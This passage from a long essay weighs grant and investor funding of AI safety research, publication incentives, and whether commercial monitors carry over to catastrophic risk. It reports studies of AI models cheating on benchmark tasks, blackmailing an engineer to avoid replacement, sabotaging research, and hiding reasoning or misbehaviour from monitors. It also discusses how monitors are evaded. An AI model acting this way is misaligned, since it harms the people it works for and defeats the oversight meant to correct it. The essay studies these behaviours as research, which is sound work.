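Publicly funded research also favoured quick cancer trials, about two-thirds as strongly as privately funded research did. Some of this preference is reasonable because patients benefit from getting a drug sooner, but it is a reason not to assume that grants protect slow research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was under no pressure from customers when it turned away from mathematical theory because it doubted that results would come in time.

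Grantmakers can also shift research agendas. When a funder announces a topic, organisations adapt their plans to it. Those that win grants hire specialists and publish results, which makes their next application strongest on the same topic.

By about the start of November 2024, Open Philanthropy's public database listed $28 million of technical AI safety grants for the year, with 68% of the money going to evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Most of the evaluation and benchmark grants came from a single call for proposals. Recorded grants for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

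These figures are rough because the grants were sorted mostly by name, two months of the year remained, and some approved grants were not yet in the database. Money for training new safety researchers often came from a different programme. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* later put spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million, so the database total was not too high. That is only 15% of the $168 million that the funder committed in 2024 to technical safety, security and the growth of the field together. The 68% is therefore a better guide to which technical research it favoured that year than to how it divided its wider budget.

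Concentrating funding on benchmarks can still be a good bet. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them, and a frightening result may persuade people to pay for safeguards. Critics answer that a benchmark can show that a system is dangerous without making anyone stop building it. Government use gives the funder some feedback, but it doesn't show whether a test changed any decision. A company selling filters learns much faster whether its customers think the filters work.

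A grantmaker usually wants a safer world, as the researcher does, so if it backs the wrong topic, better evidence might change its mind. But a customer who declines to pay for other people's safety has not made a mistake, so feedback will not correct the choice.

The larger worry is that so few people make these judgments. The funders in Manifund's table gave roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025, with some money counted twice. About $400 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so a good idea that its staff overlook may go unfunded for a long time.

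Someone who needs a few months' salary can try many funders, while an organisation that needs $10 million a year depends on very few. Manifund made 234 grants through its own platform in 2025 with about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. Coefficient's 226 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million.

Manifund's newer figures are not broken down by research area, so they cannot show whether evaluations still dominate. Coefficient's largest recent grants went to alignment research (Resolution), control research (Redwood) and data on AI progress (Epoch AI), which suggests a wider mix. These three grants make it unlikely that the 68% figure still holds, though they are not a full breakdown.

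### The two agendas side by side

The differences below are tendencies. An organisation with both kinds of funding, such as Apollo, may have some of each.

| | Mostly equity | Mostly grants | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics with no buyer, such as alignment theory | Rare | Possible, if a grantmaker is interested | Observed |
| Research that takes many years | Less likely | Somewhat more likely | Observed in cancer trials, inferred for AI safety |
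| Usual direction of drift | Towards capability tests, training environments and products for ordinary businesses | Towards whatever large funders are asking for | Inferred for equity; observed for grants in one funder's 2024 record |
| Basic research after a nonprofit becomes a company | Can gain priority, at least at first | Not applicable | Observed at Apollo only, over a few months |
| How soon an unwanted project ends | Often quickly, when sales or investment stop | Often slowly, when a grant comes up for renewal | Inferred |
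| Checking whether a shared test predicts future behaviour | Little reason to pay, since competitors benefit too | A natural use of the money | Inferred from drug research |
| Questions that need a developer's private data | Depend on the developer | Depend on the developer | Observed for both |

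## What gets published

Safety research helps people outside a company only if they can see the results. Companies mostly publish when doing so also helps the business.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Delaney and colleagues expect developers with a good reputation for safety to attract better staff and more customers, and publishing papers is one way to earn that reputation. Publishing also helps with hiring directly, because some researchers will accept lower pay for a job that lets them publish. A paper about a new attack can bring in sales too, since it shows a bank's security team that the problem exists and that the company understands it. If developers start citing a company's test when they release models, that company becomes the obvious one to hire for more testing.

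The most familiar reason for a company to withhold research is that competitors can copy what it publishes. Delaney and colleagues add that some safety methods make models more capable, so a developer that shares one may strengthen its rivals. Evaluators' contracts can stop them from publishing what they learn about a client's model. A vendor also gains little from reporting that its detector works no better than a carefully written prompt.

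Security is a good reason to withhold some findings, but outsiders can't easily check when it applies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish some safety information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Readers don't know which reason applies to a given withheld document. Anthropic is therefore giving METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments, so readers will get the judgement of someone who has seen the evidence but not all the evidence itself.

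Sometimes research goes unpublished because nobody wants to write the paper. If a team costs $1 million a year, six weeks of writing costs about $115,000, which a startup may prefer to spend on its product.

These motives affect each kind of output differently. The last column is a prediction from the incentives, not a count:

| Output | Main reason to publish | Main reason to withhold | Likely result |
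|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on a method | Attracts staff and customers | Competitors can copy the method | Often published, perhaps after the product is on sale |
| Code | More people adopt the tool | Gives away the product | Free basic version, paid extras |
| Dataset or test questions | Others use and cite the test | Expensive to make, and models may train on the answers | Scores published, most questions kept private |
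| Failed experiment | Saves other people time | Looks bad, and saves competitors time too | Rarely published |
| Test of a named client's model | Shows that developers trust the company | The contract, and the risk of losing the client | Published if the client agrees |

### Delayed papers in the life sciences

University biologists have worked closely with companies for decades, so there is better evidence about secrecy in their field than in AI safety. Blumenthal (1997) reported a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists in the United States. About 20% of them, or 410 people, had delayed a publication by more than six months. According to Krimsky (2018), 28% of those 410 did so to slow the release of results they didn't want known. That is about 115 people, or 5–6% of everyone who answered.

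*Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* points out that this group includes both scientists who censored themselves and those whose sponsors delayed a paper. In one well-known case of sponsor pressure, Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop researchers at the University of California from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than generic versions.

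Blumenthal concluded that withholding results was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial scientists. That doesn't prove that business ties cause secrecy, because productive scientists have more results to withhold and are more attractive to companies. The respondents all worked at universities, so the survey is only indirect evidence about what companies do with their own research. Some scientists may also have been reluctant to admit withholding results.

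In a later survey of more than 1,800 life scientists led by Blumenthal, 44% of geneticists and 32% of the others reported withholding data. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that those who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. This pattern is similar, and its cause is also uncertain.

Most American and Canadian research universities now limit how long a sponsor can delay a paper, usually to less than six months. One scientist interviewed for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* said companies typically take 30 to 60 days to check a paper and have ways to drag the process out. Safety researchers could ask a startup for a similar limit before they join, but it would have to be short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a finding published six months late might describe a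 model that few people still used.

### What happens after a patent

A company can also publish a discovery and then restrict its use. Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder The Free Flow Of Scientific Knowledge*, studied whether other scientists build less on a published discovery once it is patented.

The journal *Nature Biotechnology* published 340 research articles from 1997 to 1999, and 169 of them described a discovery that was also covered by an American patent. The patent office granted these patents about three years, on average, after the article appeared. Until then, other scientists could read the article while no patent was in force.

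Murray and Stern compared each patented article's citations before and after the patent was granted, and used articles without patents to estimate how citations would have changed without it. Suppose patented articles fall from 10 citations a year to 8, while similar unpatented ones fall from 10 to 9. The patent then accounts for the drop from 9 to 8, or about 11%.

Citations to patented articles actually fell by about 10–20%. In an earlier version of the paper, Murray and Stern (2005) estimated 9–17%. The average article received about nine citations a year, so a patent meant roughly one or two fewer. The effect grew over time and was clearest for articles with authors from universities or government. A patent lawyer judged that at least 27 of 34 unpatented articles could have had patents too, which makes the comparison between patented and unpatented articles more convincing.

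The study shows that restrictions can discourage later research even when anyone can read the original paper. It doesn't cover discoveries that companies never published, and citations don't measure use in products. Murray and Stern were also cautious about what caused the fall in citations. Some scientists may have feared terms like those DuPont set for the Oncomouse, a mouse that Harvard researchers had engineered to develop cancer. DuPont, which held the licence, demanded rights over later discoveries made with the mouse and wanted to review papers that used it.

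A safety startup is more likely to keep its code or data private than to rely on patents. If private code discourages other researchers about as much as a patent does, publishing only the paper still provides most of the benefit. But private code could easily discourage them more, because a patent at least describes the method in full.

### Gray Swan's public tests

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on its safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat instead of doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according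 to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

These results are useful to the public because most published safety data comes from the developers themselves. A company that wants an agent to handle its accounts can look up which agents cheat least, and a developer whose agent ranks near the bottom has a reason to improve it. Anyone can reuse the results for free if they credit Gray Swan.

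The tracker is also good advertising. Every reused chart carries Gray Swan's name, and journalists can download press kits with its logo. Gray Swan's public hacking contests also attract attention, and they supply attacks for the company to use in its tests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models.

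If the tracker costs $1 million a year and wins Gray Swan four contracts that each bring in $300,000 after costs, it earns $200,000 more than it costs, even though readers pay nothing. But the same reasoning favours tests that make news. A company that publishes for attention would probably not retest an old model that thousands of hospitals still use, because the test might cost $20,000 and bring in no customers.

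Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it may be ranking its own customers. In its announcement, which IT Business Net carried in 2026 under the title *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement*, the company says that it pays for the public tests itself, decides what to publish and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Some of its results are also evidence against favouritism. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, yet its models were among the worst for cheating, and one was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest.

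A company that sells protection could instead be tempted to make models look dangerous. The tracker's list of changes includes a result for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after one of Gray Swan's products, so the tracker can promote a product as well as the company.

Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The best check is to compare the results with other people's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by FAR.AI, the grant-funded nonprofit, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get dangerous help from them. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also did best in Gray Swan's cheating test. This is only loose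 support for Gray Swan's results, since the two groups tested different failures on different models.

AISI, the British government's testing institute, has also published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports that cheating occurred in all of the institute's capability evaluations. So at least some of this information would be public without Gray Swan, though probably not a regularly updated comparison of so many models.

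### Open releases that later close

A company can stop sharing when its business changes. Until 2023, HashiCorp let anyone use the code of Terraform, its popular tool for setting up servers. It then barred competitors from using new versions in rival products. Other companies continued developing the last open version under the name OpenTofu.

No AI safety startup has yet had such a well-known reversal, but most of them are only a few years old. Open code gives users some protection because they can keep the version they have. A public tracker with private questions protects them less. If Gray Swan closed its tracker, people could still use the old scores, but nobody else could run the same tests on next year's models.

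### Would the research otherwise exist?

BlueDot Impact accepts that companies have a reason to hide what they learn, but argues that the alternative to hidden research may be no research. If a startup's investors would never have funded a nonprofit, and its engineers would otherwise have built shopping apps, anything the startup publishes is a gain. Even its unpublished work may protect its customers.

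The reply holds only if companies add people and money to AI safety instead of just taking staff from nonprofits, a condition BlueDot Impact states itself. If a startup has ten researchers who each produce two useful results a year, and it publishes a quarter of those results, it publishes five a year. At a nonprofit, each researcher would have published 80% of their results, or 1.6 a year.

| Researchers taken from nonprofits and not replaced | Public results gained | Public results lost | Net change per year |
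|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.8 | about 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 9.6 | −4.6 |

With these numbers, the public sees fewer results once the startup hires more than three of its ten researchers from nonprofits that can't replace them. Nobody has measured how many such researchers real safety startups hire.

A company's hidden research may also displace work that someone else might have done openly a year or two later, because a grantmaker may decide not to fund them if a company already seems to be working on the problem. Employees who change jobs take much of what they know with them, though, so hidden research rarely stays completely hidden.

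BlueDot Impact's best-known example of a generous company is Volvo, whose decision to share its seat-belt patent saved a million lives by one estimate. Tesla and Toyota later opened up patents on electric and hybrid cars. All three companies made their money from selling cars, so they could share these inventions and still have a product to sell. A startup whose only product is a detector for deceptive AI would have nothing left to sell if it gave the detector away.

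Frontier developers are more like Volvo. They sell access to models, so they can publish a safety method without losing their main product, as long as it doesn't also help competitors build better models. But Volvo's patent already showed how the belt worked and would eventually have expired, while an AI company faces no deadline for disclosing a method it keeps secret.

### What grant-funded groups keep back

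Grants don't guarantee openness either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relies on donations, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared the results could speed up the development of dangerous AI. A nonprofit that learns how to make a model help with a biological weapon also has good reason not to publish the method.

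Academics also refuse each other's requests for ordinary reasons. Krimsky reports that 47% of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published paper had at least one request denied.

Some nonprofits also depend on donations from people who work for the companies they study. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It accepts no money that would give a funder control over what it publishes, and it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. A company that ranks its own customers could also publish the share of its revenue that comes from them.

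Existing counts of papers don't show whether grant-funded groups publish a larger share of their safety work. Delaney and colleagues counted papers from three developers, and Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities. Neither count separates investor-funded startups from grant-funded nonprofits, and neither can include unpublished work.

Medicine offers a partial comparison. In the survey behind *Predictors of clinical trial data sharing*, researchers gave mostly similar reasons for withholding data regardless of who funded the trial. The exception was protecting patients, which was cited by 24% of researchers with industry funding, 42% with government funding and 44% with nonprofit funding. These percentages cover only the reasons for withholding data, so they don't show which group shared more.

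Grants might make the most difference by getting failed experiments published. A nonprofit that needs its grant renewed would rather write about a success, just as a company would. But a grantmaker can require a short public account of what didn't work before making the next payment. A startup's investors could ask for the same, but they would seldom want its competitors to read it.

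## Whether commercial safety work prepares for catastrophic risks

Publishing a safety method reduces catastrophic risk only if the method still works on systems that could cause a catastrophe. Most commercial safety work deals with failures customers have already experienced, such as a leaked password or a false promise of a refund. Its wider value depends on transfer, meaning how well the resulting methods, data and skills work on far more capable systems.

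### Products that might do both

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that some products, such as monitoring, evaluation software and interpretability tools, can earn money and also make "AGI" safer. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can automate safety research, for example by running a project that would take an expert six months or longer. He is less sure about systems well beyond that level.

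The argument starts from Hobbhahn's forecast that AI able to automate research will be a scaled-up version of today's models, with the same basic design and much more training on much longer tasks. If so, a company with good evaluation software can adapt it to a new model faster than a newcomer could build its own from nothing. Even if a future model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, the code it sends to other systems will probably stay readable for longer, so a monitor can still check the code.

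The commercial and catastrophic problems also have to overlap. Companies pay to stop agents from leaking data, while catastrophic-risk researchers worry about a model that schemes inside the company that built it. Hobbhahn accepts that these are mostly different problems. But both may need the same method, such as a monitor with reliable scores, and sometimes the same safeguard, since access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also stop a misaligned AI. A company can improve these methods faster by working on the commercial problem because it sees many more cases of it.

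Selling a product also gives a company records of how agents fail in real work. One commenter on the essay thought these records could supply realistic, reproducible examples of misalignment, which many research projects lack. But the records may contain a customer's private code, so the vendor might be unable to share its best examples. It could still test its own methods on them, but other researchers would learn much less.

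Hobbhahn's other main reason is money for computing. He imagines largely automated systems that design, run and improve safety tests, and expected that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that venture capitalists move faster than philanthropists on average. Investors may still be faster, but grantmakers can now provide sums of this size, as Coefficient Giving did for Resolution.

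Hobbhahn attaches strict conditions to this argument. He thinks a safety product is an actively bad idea if pleasing customers doesn't also make advanced systems safer, because the company will get "pulled sideways" into more profitable work. Theory and most governance research should stay outside companies that need a profit. Anyone who thinks missing theory is the main obstacle to safety should reject the argument, since a better monitor would not supply the theory. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the strongest candidate but says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

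### Capacity that founders could redirect later

AE Studio, a consulting company that also does alignment research, makes a case for startups that depends less on their first product. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues that startups build teams with experience finishing projects together, teach people useful skills, and make some of them rich enough to fund others. If a more important alignment problem appears in a few years, those people and that money could go to it. Investors would also get practice by investing thousands of dollars now, before they have to invest millions or billions.

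AE's own plan follows this pattern. When it published the essay, most of its consulting was unrelated to alignment, but it intended to move the business towards alignment as demand grew.

AE takes seriously the worry that customer-focused companies will develop ideas that stop working on more capable models. It thinks researchers could probably detect when an idea breaks down, and that a demonstration would persuade more people than a theoretical argument. Repeated improvement might also turn an idea that fails at scale into one that works. These answers are reasonable for a filter that starts missing more insults, but weaker for a model that hides its behaviour, because the people testing it may not notice that their method has stopped working.

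### Alignment work that raises a product's value

The alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax can be negative, because some alignment methods make a system more useful. Its main example is RLHF, which developers adopted because it made better chatbots. The essay also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF made large models more capable but made smaller ones, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, somewhat less capable.

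If more methods were like this, developers would adopt them even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* later made the same case to policymakers and investors who associate safety with delay and lost sales.

One commenter doubted that RLHF has a negative tax. People who compare answers usually reward helpfulness and good behaviour together. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be more useful, so rewarding good behaviour probably reduces usefulness even if RLHF increases it overall. The reply was that RLHF is responsible for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base version, which goes far beyond refusals. That explains why developers use RLHF, but it doesn't show that training for harmlessness adds at least as much usefulness as it takes away.

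Another commenter argued that alignment work may improve products on average even if a safe version of a very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. Suppose a developer can spend $3 million training its agent to follow instructions, which brings in an extra $5 million. Checking the agent for hidden goals would cost another $4 million and bring in only $1 million more. The developer gains $2 million from the training but would lose $3 million on the checks. If safety requires both, the developer would spend $7 million to bring in $6 million, so it has a financial reason to do only the training.

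### Why fixing today's failures might not help

Customers reward a company for fixing failures that customers can see. A more capable AI might deliberately conceal its failures, and a tool built to catch unintentional mistakes could miss them.

Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times a month, 90 times openly and 10 times while hiding what it does. A monitor catches 81 of the open cases and one of the hidden ones. The developer uses the caught cases to train the model, and open misbehaviour falls from 90 cases to 10. The monitor now catches nine open cases and one hidden case. Caught cases have fallen by 88%, from 82 to 10, but half of the remaining misbehaviour is hidden. The training could even make things worse if the model learns to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

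Greater reliability also encourages companies to use AI more. If a monitor prevents half of an agent's harmful actions, but the owner then gives the agent three times as much work, total harm rises by 50%. A commenter told Hobbhahn that a "safety monitor" might in practice make AI reliable enough for commercial use, and suggested asking whether a company that cared only about profit would build the same thing.

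Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors may make consumer applications more capable. But he thought monitors were unlikely to advance the most powerful models, which hundreds of people at the developers already work on full-time. He also saw little harm in letting other companies write code faster. The commenter replied that better commercial products make it more profitable to develop the underlying models. That effect is probably small for one monitoring startup. It would be larger if a whole industry made agents reliable, and unreliability had been the main thing keeping banks and hospitals from using them.

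Some people who advise founders recommend trying a nonprofit first. They think for-profits distort incentives far more than nonprofits do, because grantmakers usually share a safety researcher's aim and customers usually don't. A nonprofit that raises $3 million and spends 80% of it on catastrophic-risk research puts $2.4 million into that work, more than the $2 million from a company that raises $20 million and spends 10% on it. Still, a company may be the only option for expensive research if the few funders who could afford it have said no.

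### Losing the warnings

A more unusual objection is that preventing small failures can be harmful because people learn from them. On this view, visible accidents make companies and governments worry, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of accidents, and people relax again, even if the hidden danger is growing. A product that prevents visible failures may therefore only replace work that somebody would have done after the next accident. It may also delay a law or treaty that a larger accident would have produced.

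Researchers use model failures as warnings. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that it is about to be replaced and finds evidence of an engineer's affair, which it can use for blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Anthropic has since trained blackmail out of its newer models, as far as the same tests can show, so anyone who wants to demonstrate it to policymakers now has to use an older model.

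The Hugging Face attack also fits the thermostat account, because it gave developers a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety than any theoretical argument had.

Safety companies probably should not leave small failures alone, because these failures hurt people and nobody can ensure that a useful warning will come before an irreversible disaster. It would also be risky for developers to hold back control methods until models are capable enough to need them, as some critics would prefer. Nobody knows exactly when that will be, and engineers find many of a monitor's flaws only by using it.

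Preventing an accident also doesn't have to remove the warning it would have given. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a database can record the attempt, and the vendor can publish the number of such attempts without naming customers. If legislators and company boards respond to these near misses about as strongly as they respond to accidents, the objection is mostly answered, but it becomes much stronger if they act only after real damage.

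### How similar future systems will be

Safety training has already failed to transfer once, when chatbots became agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in a test. Nearly all of the models' training in harmless behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. This worked well enough for chatbots but left gaps once a model could read emails and act by itself. The researchers think the models then reverted to what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

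Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct by training on situations much like their three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples. But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits.

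This is close to what critics of commercial work predict. A customer who complains about blackmail would be satisfied once the model stopped blackmailing people, but the model might still misbehave in other situations, and the developer would have lost a useful test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost stopped blackmailing after this kind of training, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

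Other training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Although the tests were very different, requiring the AI itself to act, training on these conversations cut the misconduct rate to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through further training aimed at harmlessness.

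So methods can transfer, but a company may have to look beyond the failure its customer reported to find a method that does. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they caution that the methods might become less effective as models improve.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, an older reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the right action, then trained it to solve math and coding problems. It did better on multiple-choice questions similar to those documents, but on tests where it acted as an agent, it did no better on average than a model that wasn't trained on the documents. A third model, trained on documents about AI systems choosing the wrong action, also did about as well.

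These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI used different documents and left out later safety training to isolate the documents' effect. But a buyer should be wary of a vendor that demonstrates an alignment method only on questions resembling the training data.

The most encouraging result concerns failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

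That supports Hobbhahn's claim that companies and nonprofits can automate useful safety work. It supports his claim about capital less strongly, because each attempt trained the target model for only about 30 minutes on a single AI chip, and work on the largest models would cost much more. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that any commercial model would probably go through. The agents also had a score to improve, but no comparable score exists for a goal that a model successfully hides.

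A more immediate problem is that monitoring products that depend on reading an agent's reasoning may lose some of their value within a model generation or two. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Products that check commands should last longer, as Hobbhahn expects, though a harmful plan can consist entirely of innocent-looking commands.

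Lindsey is also fairly pessimistic about training, and writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues at the same company had reported more hopeful results.

Public test results can't yet show how well monitors would work against a model that tries to evade them. Anthropic has built a benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, from records of evasive behaviour that exploits the blind spots of leading monitors. Developers also test their monitors on invented attacks, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that developers publish too little about the results for outsiders to judge the monitors.

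Good behaviour by current models doesn't show that commercial safety work prepares for catastrophic risks. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) says that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

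A monitoring company could produce better evidence by keeping an unchanged copy of its product and testing it on each new generation of models, including some trained to evade monitors. If a copy from 2026 still caught 90% of honest mistakes in 2028 but only 20% of hidden sabotage, its effectiveness would have carried over to newer models' accidents but not to their deception.

Testing an unchanged copy of the product is harsh, because a vendor would normally update it. A fairer test could compare the updated product with a monitor that a second, equally skilled team builds from scratch for the 2028 models. If the vendor's product reached the same detection rate for hidden sabotage a year before the second team's, commercial experience would have given the vendor a head start. That head start would help little if the first catastrophically dangerous AI had an entirely different design.

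### Whether anyone redirects the capacity

AE's argument holds only if people who succeed with ordinary products later turn to harder problems. Critics expect the opposite because work on current models is interesting, well paid and increasingly urgent, and may draw away researchers who used to think about future systems.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards present-day problems. Anthropic's team once focused on fully understanding how neural networks work. According to Lindsey, it now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model attacked a real computer system. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's team also gave up its more ambitious programme to work on problems where it can measure progress.

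These moves only partly support the critics. Both teams work inside large developers, so their moves can't show what startups do after a success. Google DeepMind's team still chooses problems that it thinks matter for advanced AI. Lindsey's reasons include real misbehaviour and the growing difficulty of reading models' thoughts, both relevant to loss of control. If today's failures are becoming more like the feared ones, working on them is a less serious diversion than it would have been in 2022.

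Apollo has moved in the other direction, putting basic research on scheming ahead of evaluations after it became a company. There is also decent evidence that people redirect money, such as the donations from Anthropic's employees to Transluce. But those employees' wealth comes from a company that trains the most capable models, and a successful monitoring startup would produce far less wealth.

Whether commercial safety work helps prepare for catastrophic risks depends heavily on when dangerous systems arrive. Suppose 20 startups employ 15 people each for three years, and 75 of those 300 people would otherwise have done catastrophic-risk research. The field loses 225 person-years of that research. Two of the startups succeed and grow to 200 employees each, and one of them moves half its staff to catastrophic-risk research. Those 100 people need two and a quarter years to make up for the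 lost work. If dangerous systems arrive before then, it would have been better to do the research at the start.

Researchers could test which side is right by following a group of safety startups from their founding, including those that fail. Each startup could report yearly how many staff hours it spent on catastrophic-risk research that no customer had ordered, and how much its founders and early employees gave to such research elsewhere. If those numbers rose after companies became profitable, that would be good evidence for AE's argument. A few generous founders would not be enough, because the argument is about safety startups as a group.

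### Who would do the work otherwise

If a safety product is profitable, people worried about catastrophe may not need to build it, because developers have commercial reasons to fund safety work until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. When a nonprofit or startup does work that a developer was about to pay for, the amount of safety research hardly changes, and the developer may spend some of the savings on making its models more capable.

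The negative alignment tax strengthens this objection. The more clearly a method pays for itself, the more likely a profit-seeking company is to develop it anyway. A founder motivated by safety therefore adds the most by building a product that is barely profitable, or one that others don't yet expect to be profitable.

Hobbhahn thinks customers may be willing to buy many safety products that don't exist yet, but an ordinary company could take years to notice the demand. He also expects a company interested only in profit to build worse tools, because the people who best understand advanced risks mostly work at nonprofits and frontier developers. Such a company would react to failures after they happened, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

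Monitoring gives each side some support. With so many competing products, protection against deleted files and leaked passwords would almost certainly exist without Apollo. Apollo's contribution is more likely to be Watcher's rarer checks for deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

Comparing when competing products add each safeguard would help to measure that contribution. If three ordinary security companies release a monitor for deceptive agents in the same quarter as Apollo, Apollo has probably added very little. If nobody else offers one for two years, Apollo's customers have had two years of protection they would otherwise have lacked. The dates can mislead when competitors copy a product after seeing it sell, because a quick copy may mean that the first company created the market. Interviewing the competitors' engineers about when and why they began work would help to show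 whether they copied the product or developed their own independently.
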